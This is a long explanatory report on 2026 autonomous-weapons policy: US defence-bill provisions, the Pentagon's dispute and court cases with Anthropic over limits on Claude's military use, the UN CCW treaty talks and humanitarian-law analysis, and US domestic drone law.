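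Investigators could use the required records to answer questions they can't answer from wreckage, such as whether the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia selected its own target, provided the log survived the crash. The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record might have helped the Patriot crews in 2003.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that the weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, leaving far fewer people to do more work.

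The draft bans the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Congress was still considering the defence bill on 3 December 2026, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were weighing whether to add stricter chip export controls to it. It is unclear whether the final version will include the autonomous weapons provisions.

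### A new command and an audit

While Congress considers new rules, the Pentagon is reorganising to use more drones. In the summer of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager position for offensive and defensive uncrewed weapons that reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

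*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command should start limited operations by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to integrate the armed forces and industry so that they can quickly build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons.

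A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate committee's draft, which recommends creating a robotics and autonomous systems command, might provide it. The memo proposes that, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary delegate powers he already has.

The Directive covers every part of the department, so the new command would need the usual approvals to use its drones. But Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the Directive lists the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies as the organisations that develop weapons and submit them for review. If the new command will buy its own weapons, the revised Directive should explicitly give it the same duties. Otherwise it might be unclear whether the command or the service that supplies the crews must request the review.

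There is also some doubt about how well the Pentagon follows its existing rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, produced the watchdog report that NPR covered in October 2026 on lapses in following the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Such lapses matter for the Directive because senior officials must check, among other things, that a weapon is compatible with DoD's AI principles. They do not make this check for exempt weapons, so an inattentive programme office could ignore the guidelines for longer.

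### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, details what happened next, most of it undisputed.

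In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but insisted on prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, so an analyst could probably have used Claude to help rank fifty buildings that might contain a command post. But if the army had sent the list straight to armed drones and no person had chosen among the buildings, the use would probably have counted as lethal autonomous warfare.

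Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave technical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. It gave a moral reason as well, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

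The limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk, and it had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he also said that if the company didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

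Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. A formal determination followed on 3 March.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile because the designation treated Claude as too dangerous to use, while the Defense Production Act would have treated it as essential.

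### Two courts with different answers

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The federal court in California ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The court also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

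The government's evidence was thin. It gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions the memorandum was supposed to justify. The government first claimed that Anthropic might have a secret way into Claude after delivery, but later backed away from this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was unconvinced, partly because the Pentagon had continued negotiating with Anthropic right after calling it a threat.

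The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "black box".

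Those two judges ruled for the government on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's job and that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different measures. The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, while the California ruling rejects the wider penalties, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. But the courts disagree about how much evidence the government needs. Katsas and Rao's worry about unpredictability would apply to every large language model, so the California court gave it little weight as a reason for singling out one company.

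Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and judges may be more reluctant to intervene in a dispute about military equipment.

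### What other companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of that month. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its published terms barred the Pentagon from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

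OpenAI's limit sounds close to Anthropic's but probably prohibits much less. The Directive requires human judgement but does not require a person to approve each target, so an autonomous weapon that passed both senior reviews might comply with OpenAI's terms. If the Pentagon loosened the Directive, the contract could permit more with no change to its wording.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Former service secretaries and several technology trade associations also filed in support of Anthropic.

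### Whether a supplier may limit lawful military use

The main argument for the government is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

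This objection would be very strong if Anthropic had tried to decide which wars or strikes to support. A company that let the army use its model against one country but not another would in effect be making foreign policy. But Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations. Its two limits applied no matter who was fighting, and the Pentagon knew about them before it came to rely on Claude.

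The government has a better point about dependence. Replacing a model can take months once it is part of many military systems, and officers need to know that they can use their equipment in an emergency. If hundreds of drones attacked a base, its commander might want to let Claude assign targets to the base's interceptors but be unsure whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, with no time to ask a lawyer. The phrase could be read to cover a defence that destroys only machines, so even a well-meant limit can make a commander hesitate during an attack.

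Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability. The company that trained a model often knows more than its customers about how the model fails. If a manufacturer says that a lorry can carry ten tonnes, an army that loads it with twenty is taking a foolish risk, even if the load is lawful. The Pentagon could reply that it tests its own weapons and needs only the manufacturer's warning, not its permission. That reply is fair if the weapon goes through the senior reviews, but weaker if the deputy secretary has waived them or if the model is part of separate targeting software that the Directive doesn't cover.

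Doubts about Claude's reliability can't justify a permanent limit, though. If a later version made fewer mistakes than human operators in realistic tests, Anthropic would have to drop this objection or defend the limit on moral grounds alone. Companies are entitled to moral objections, but the Pentagon has less reason to defer to those, because Congress and the president are supposed to make such choices for the country.

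The Pentagon did not need to blacklist Anthropic. The California court emphasised that it was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but other suppliers also have reason to worry. An engineer who finds that a targeting model confuses ambulances with army lorries should tell the Pentagon, but the engineer's employer may be less willing to pass this on if it has seen a competitor lose far more than one contract after saying that its product wasn't ready.

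Even so, company limits are a poor way to control autonomous weapons. Each company's limits cover only its own products, and the Pentagon can turn to another supplier that accepts broader terms. Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon followed the company's limits. A law like the Senate committee's draft would apply to every supplier and to weapons the Pentagon builds itself. It would also change what "all lawful uses" means, so a company that accepted that term would no longer be agreeing to whatever the Pentagon's current policy allows.

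## Humanitarian law and the treaty talks

Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and even governments that oppose a new treaty accept this. But the people who wrote its rules were thinking of soldiers, who usually decide to attack shortly before they fire. With an autonomous weapon, hours may pass between a person's decision and the strike. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have spent more than ten years discussing whether the existing rules are adequate for this delay. In November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, but they told their expert group to draft an "instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding.

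### Who has to judge, and when

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS places legal obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". So a person, not the drone's software, applies the rule of distinction, by deciding that the software can tell tanks from buses reliably enough for a particular attack in a particular place.

Proportionality is harder to settle in advance. A planner can program a limit on civilian deaths for each tank destroyed, but a tank about to break through the front matters more than one waiting for repairs, and the software may be unable to distinguish the two.

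Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives these judgements to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Britain's delegate told the expert group in its final week that people judge the expected effects and military advantage, then use "measures of control" to put that judgement into practice, according to the United Nations transcript. The Red Cross similarly told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in each specific attack.

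States disagree more about when people must exercise judgement. Israel objected to wording that might require a human determination for every use, because it thinks people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design and the limits they set beforehand. Norway's delegate said a decision before activation is sometimes but not always enough. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so people have to reassess an attack when circumstances change and call it off if necessary.

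### A weapon launched at noon that strikes at six

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at noon and sets it to attack any armoured vehicle that reaches a river crossing. Surveillance that morning showed no civilians there. At three, families fleeing a nearby village stop at the crossing to wait for a boat. At six, an enemy armoured vehicle arrives. The software correctly identifies the vehicle and the munition strikes, killing the crew and 15 civilians.

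The commander could say that she expected no civilian deaths when she made her decision. The law does judge her by what she could reasonably have known, not by the result. Singapore's delegate made the same point in Geneva, saying that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction.

But at noon she had to predict whether civilians would be at the crossing at six, and an empty crossing in the morning was weak evidence of that. If there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that civilians will arrive and stay, the chance that they are there after six hours is about 47 per cent. If a strike would kill 15 people whenever civilians were present, the expected toll at six is about seven deaths. She should have weighed the vehicle's military value against that toll, and considered whether a shorter time limit would have been enough.

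Her duties also continue after noon. If another drone shows her the families at three and she still has a radio link to the munition, she must call it off. If a drone is available but nobody is using it to watch the crossing, not knowing about the families doesn't excuse her, because the duty of constant care includes making feasible checks.

The case is hardest when she sees the families but jamming has cut the link. The law can't require her to do the impossible at three, so the question is whether, at noon, she should have expected the jamming. If jamming was common there, she could have set the munition to deactivate itself after an hour and launched another if the crossing was still clear. This would have used more munitions and perhaps let some vehicles through.

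Ireland and Norway wanted the Geneva text to require that people remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that nobody could do this in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway replied that under its wording people must be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law requires one, but don't need constant control. That answer fits both the ship's crew, who have no time for a second judgement, and the commander at the crossing, who has three hours.

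Pakistan's delegate explained why a duty to be careful is not enough. The duty sets a standard for conduct but does not ensure the ability to act. A commander might take great care when using a weapon that nobody can stop afterwards.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which the campaign group named itself, requires states to check new weapons before using them. They must determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The protocol doesn't prescribe a method, but reviewers typically ask:

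1. Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon?
2. Would it by its nature cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at a military target and limit its effects?
4. Which restrictions would make its use lawful?

For the munition at the crossing, the answer to the third question depends on test results. Reviewers would need to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, in what weather, and whether the munition still deactivates itself after losing its link. They might approve it for open desert but prohibit it near towns.

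A review can't settle whether the noon launch was lawful, because it examines the weapon's normal use, not a particular attack. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. The December draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily and urged them to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. That would include significant software updates, but each state would decide which updates qualify.

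States outside the protocol have more freedom. Just before the expert group adopted its report in September, Turkey stated for the record that it would carry out the reviews only according to its own obligations, because it never joined the protocol (United Nations transcript). The United States hasn't ratified the protocol either, but the Directive still requires legal reviews.

It is also unclear how much equipment a review now has to cover. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Geneva text changed late. Earlier drafts described weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted report requires only that they be "operating together". For example, the old wording excluded a weather station that helps a missile battery but isn't needed to fire it, while the new wording might include it. The chair said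 that the meaning hadn't changed, but Sari doubts this.

On Sari's reading, states might have to review sensors and analysis programs because these tools *could* feed into an autonomous attack. This would extend reviews to some of the targeting software that the Directive leaves out. It could also make reviewers examine so much ordinary equipment that they have less time for weapons.

### When a commander is responsible

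Command responsibility makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If an operator deliberately sends the munition against a market, the operator's commander can be held responsible under this doctrine. If the munition attacks the market because of a software error, no subordinate has committed a crime, since a machine can't have a guilty mind. Prosecutors would then have to examine the commander's own decision to use the munition.

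That decision is a war crime only if the commander had the necessary state of mind. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and for a disproportionate attack the commander must know that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with commanders, holding in the Galić case that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

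The table applies these rules to the crossing and assumes that 15 civilian deaths are clearly excessive for one vehicle.

| What the commander knew | Was the attack lawful? | Is she criminally responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| She had no reason to expect the families and no way to see them | Probably | No |
| She knew refugees often used the crossing but allowed six hours | Probably not | Possibly, depending on how certain the deaths were |
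| She saw them at three and could have recalled the munition | No | Probably |
| She saw them, but jamming had cut the link | Only if she had no good reason to expect the jamming | Only if she already knew at noon what would probably happen |

Even the third case is not certain. The court's statute makes it a crime to *launch* a disproportionate attack, so a defence lawyer could argue that the commander launched a lawful one and then failed to stop it. A prosecutor could answer that the attack was still under way and the commander chose to let it continue.

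An attack can therefore be unlawful without anyone being a war criminal. The commander's army can still discipline her for carelessness, and her state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and must pay compensation where appropriate. But if the families' arrival was unforeseeable, there may be no violation and no right to compensation.

The expert group's report confirms that responsibility for using these weapons "cannot be transferred to machines". The December draft also included practical measures, such as training commanders in what a weapon can't do and investigating incidents. These measures would make prosecution easier, because a commander who has learned that a munition often loses its communications link can't later claim she didn't know.

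### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. The Red Cross, for example, proposes banning weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and limiting the rest.

The ban on targeting people would not cover the munition at the crossing, because it attacks vehicles, even though its strike kills a crew. The munition would probably fail the second tier, because it would search for six hours at a place refugees might use, and the Red Cross would limit such weapons to situations without civilians. The same munition might be acceptable if it searched an empty plain for only 20 minutes.

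The December draft had a weaker first tier. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law, all of which are already illegal to use. It added two provisions that were more useful. One prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The other barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, so governments would have had to act before a war began.

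The final report is weaker still, according to the Red Cross working paper described in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November conference. The Red Cross said the group had failed to agree on the content of any bans or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles. The final report leaves out a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for one.

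The main argument against the first tier is that it would outlaw some attacks that are lawful today. Using an accurate autonomous weapon to kill soldiers in a trench breaks no existing rule. The ban's supporters doubt that software can tell whether a soldier is surrendering or whether a man with a rifle is a farmer. If software eventually does this better than people, the supporters will have to rely on the argument from dignity.

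### The expert group's text on control

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. States should provide it through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that people can anticipate and control the effects
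- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

In the final week, the chair proposed reversing the key phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order suggested continuing human control over the weapon. Britain also approved, arguing that some of the necessary controls, such as those built into the equipment, are not human. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" in front of it might come to include a machine controlling itself. Norway was also sceptical because it saw the old phrase as already a major concession, but it was willing to consider the change.

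The chair's draft also said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the weapon's use will comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a state could meet this condition by making a sincere determination at one moment, regardless of what it could do about the weapon afterwards. Israel objected that the condition was too strict, arguing that the law doesn't require a human determination for each use.

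States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The Red Cross told them that all the measures were necessary and already very general, since none specifies a maximum area or time. Canada and Israel saw the measures as options to choose from. Nigeria and Norway asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of attacks, which he had removed. Norway called the limit a practical way to require new authorisation from a person.

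The adopted report keeps the reversed order. The chair later said its central provision requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations transcript). According to 日本時事新聞, the measures include a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on scale, target types, duration and area. States must also be able to stop or disable the weapons *as far as feasible*. This qualifier matters at the crossing because a government could say that jamming had made recall infeasible.

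Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the words about control create no new legal standard. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the result was well below its expectations, but it still wanted to negotiate from it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) makes a similar assessment. The report is probably most useful as a list of subjects for a treaty, since it doesn't settle the difficult limits.

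### What governments want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Austria also fears that without a protocol, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions.

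The United States prefers a non-binding document. In a November working paper reported by 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could revise such a document as technology changes and follow it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, since ratification can take years. But easy revision would also make it easy for governments to weaken the document.

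Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law fully applies and that there are no convincing arguments for more restrictions. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. It calls the CCW the best forum and considers talks elsewhere counterproductive. Israel also thinks existing law is sufficient and says it should require a lawful outcome without prescribing how people reach it.

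China told the same meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW if states agree on the next steps by consensus. China is more open to new rules than Russia, but under China's narrow definition a ban would affect almost none of its weapons. India has argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the discussion belongs in the CCW, where the main military powers take part.

### Votes in the General Assembly

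No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes measure general opinion better than the CCW's decisions do. The Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
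| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

India was one of the four opponents in 2023. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025. In October 2026 it again voted no, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained.

The resolutions have become more demanding. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on CCW states to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 draft called on them to proceed to negotiations. Neither is binding, and voting for such a resolution is easier for a state than accepting limits on its own weapons.

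Support for negotiating on the expert group's text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them, just over half. During the review conference, the group published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, so some may not have committed themselves.

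### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. States had several proposals for the expert group's next task. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes one by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject.

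| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | "Instrument" of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference started badly. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and the states never adopted one. But a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the most detailed account of how the wording changed:

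- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- During the night, this became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".
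- At about 2 a.m., the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said about closed meetings. The final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, doesn't name the states that objected to the agenda or give their reasons. But Jurist also attributes the failure to opposition from powers including Russia and the United States, and both countries' public positions fit Løvold's account.

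The change of verb may matter less than it seems, because UN committees have also "elaborated" binding treaties, including the convention on cybercrime. The expert group's 2021 mandate was already to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and its 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). It now has to write the instrument itself, which is progress. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the group could now fulfil its task with a non-binding document that forbids nothing.

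### What the expert group may do until 2028

The conference endorsed the September report and gave the group two years. According to 日本時事新聞, which cites the adopted final document, the group will write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing.

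The group will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Its 2028 report to the CCW states must recommend a legal form, which may be a binding protocol. The group can therefore write strict limits and even bans if every member agrees. But a single state can block the recommendation, and even if the group agrees on one, the CCW states would still have to adopt any protocol by consensus.

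A protocol also binds only the states that join it. States adopted the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in war, and the ban had 111 parties in May 2026. It is the best precedent for acting early within the CCW, but few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas drones are now central to the war in Ukraine.

### A treaty outside the CCW

The treaties on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) both followed disappointing talks in the CCW. In each case, a group of willing states started its own negotiations, where no single country could block the result. The cluster munition talks began in Oslo in February 2007 and finished 15 months later in Dublin at the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, which recorded its results in its *Final Document* (2008). By comparison, the CCW has been discussing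 autonomous weapons since 2014.

The usual objection is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. 日本時事新聞 explains that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but none of its neighbours'. Countries that border Russia have withdrawn from the landmine treaty over the same concern.

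This objection is a weaker argument for staying in the CCW than it sounds, because a CCW protocol wouldn't bind Russia either unless Russia joined it. The CCW has an advantage only if waiting for consensus eventually brings the major powers in. If they agree only to a document that permits what they already do, their participation achieves little.

A treaty can also partly work without them. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because governments can easily reinstall deleted software. A treaty among willing states would probably have most effect on what their companies develop and export, and on weapons designed to target people. Those states could give up such weapons and still use autonomous defences against missiles and tanks, though an army facing infantry assaults would be at a disadvantage.

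Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could develop the Geneva text until 2028 and take it to the General Assembly if one or two states block it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. The possibility of a vote might also make Russia and the United States more willing to compromise in the CCW, where they have more influence over the text.

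### Outside armed conflict

The CCW covers wars between states and, for states that accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. It doesn't cover riots, ordinary policing or border control in peacetime. A protocol with the same scope would not limit a police drone that could choose and shoot a suspect by itself.

Human rights law would still apply, and an autonomous weapon would have great difficulty meeting that law's strict conditions for killing. But human rights law has no specific rules on testing such a weapon, limiting where it operates or keeping a way to switch it off.

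At the Geneva talks, Panama and Pakistan wanted the text to refer to international law in general, while Israel wanted it to mention only humanitarian law. The compromise, "international law applicable in armed conflict", came from an American proposal. Norway understood the phrase to include human rights law to the extent that it applies during a war. Even on that reading, the phrase doesn't cover police use of drones in peacetime.

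States could close this gap more easily outside the CCW. Members of the landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, so the ban applies to their police and border guards as well as their armies. A treaty that banned using autonomous weapons to target people could use the same words.

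## Flying government drones over one's own country

Whether an American government agency can legally fly a drone at home depends on three separate questions: who may fly, what they may observe, and whether they may use force. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorize a police drone flight, for example, but it doesn't decide whether the officers need a warrant to film someone's garden for a week. Congress has also barred soldiers from most police work since 1878.

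### Permission from the aviation authority

FAA rules are meant to stop drones from hitting other aircraft or falling on people. A police force usually flies either under Part 107, the rules for commercial drones weighing less than 55 pounds, or under a certificate that lets it fly as a government operator on conditions written for that force.

Under the FAA's Part 107 rules, the pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in view for the whole flight unless the agency grants an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The requirement is inconvenient for police who want to launch a drone from a station roof when an emergency call comes in and fly it from a desk several miles from the scene.

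The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. They would cover public safety as well as deliveries and farming, and would keep drones at or below 400 feet, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The White House began reviewing it in July and was still doing so on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

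Part of the difficulty is that the proposal would give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, although a pilot may not see a small drone until it is very close. The proposal makes exceptions around airports and over the most densely populated areas, so a police drone over a city centre would often have to give way. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on the right-of-way rule in January, and that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions.

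Under the Department of Defense's *Guidance for the Domestic Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), military crews must also follow FAA rules and the Pentagon's agreements with the FAA. They train mostly in airspace the FAA has delegated to them. Part 108 would not affect a large drone like the Predator, which flies at around 20,000 feet under air traffic control.

### Soldiers doing police work

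The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to willfully use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The name refers to the group of people a sheriff could summon to help catch criminals.

Few courts have applied the Act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) sets out the usual test, which has three overlapping parts. Soldiers may not exercise "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory military power" over civilians, take a direct and active part in enforcing the law, or pervade the work of civilian authorities.

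The court discusses two older cases that are relevant to drones. In one, the Air Force did not violate the Act by telling civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft. In the other, an agent of the Navy's investigative service did violate it when he went looking for people who were sharing child pornography and his findings became the basis for a search warrant. An Air Force crew that happened to see a crime during a training flight could therefore probably report it, but a crew that searched a crowd for suspects would be acting much more like the Navy's agent.

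The 2025 opinion came out of the largest recent dispute over the Act. In June 2025, President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Judge Charles Breyer found that the administration had violated the Act by using armed soldiers to set up perimeters, block traffic and control crowds. The evidence included an email in which the Army coached federal agencies to replace "surveillance" with "detect, monitor, and report" in their requests for help. The test depends on what soldiers do, and the new words describe much the same activity, so the change shouldn't make it any more lawful.

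Breyer's order applied only in California, CBS News reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*. Breyer's reasoning may persuade other judges, but they don't have to follow it.

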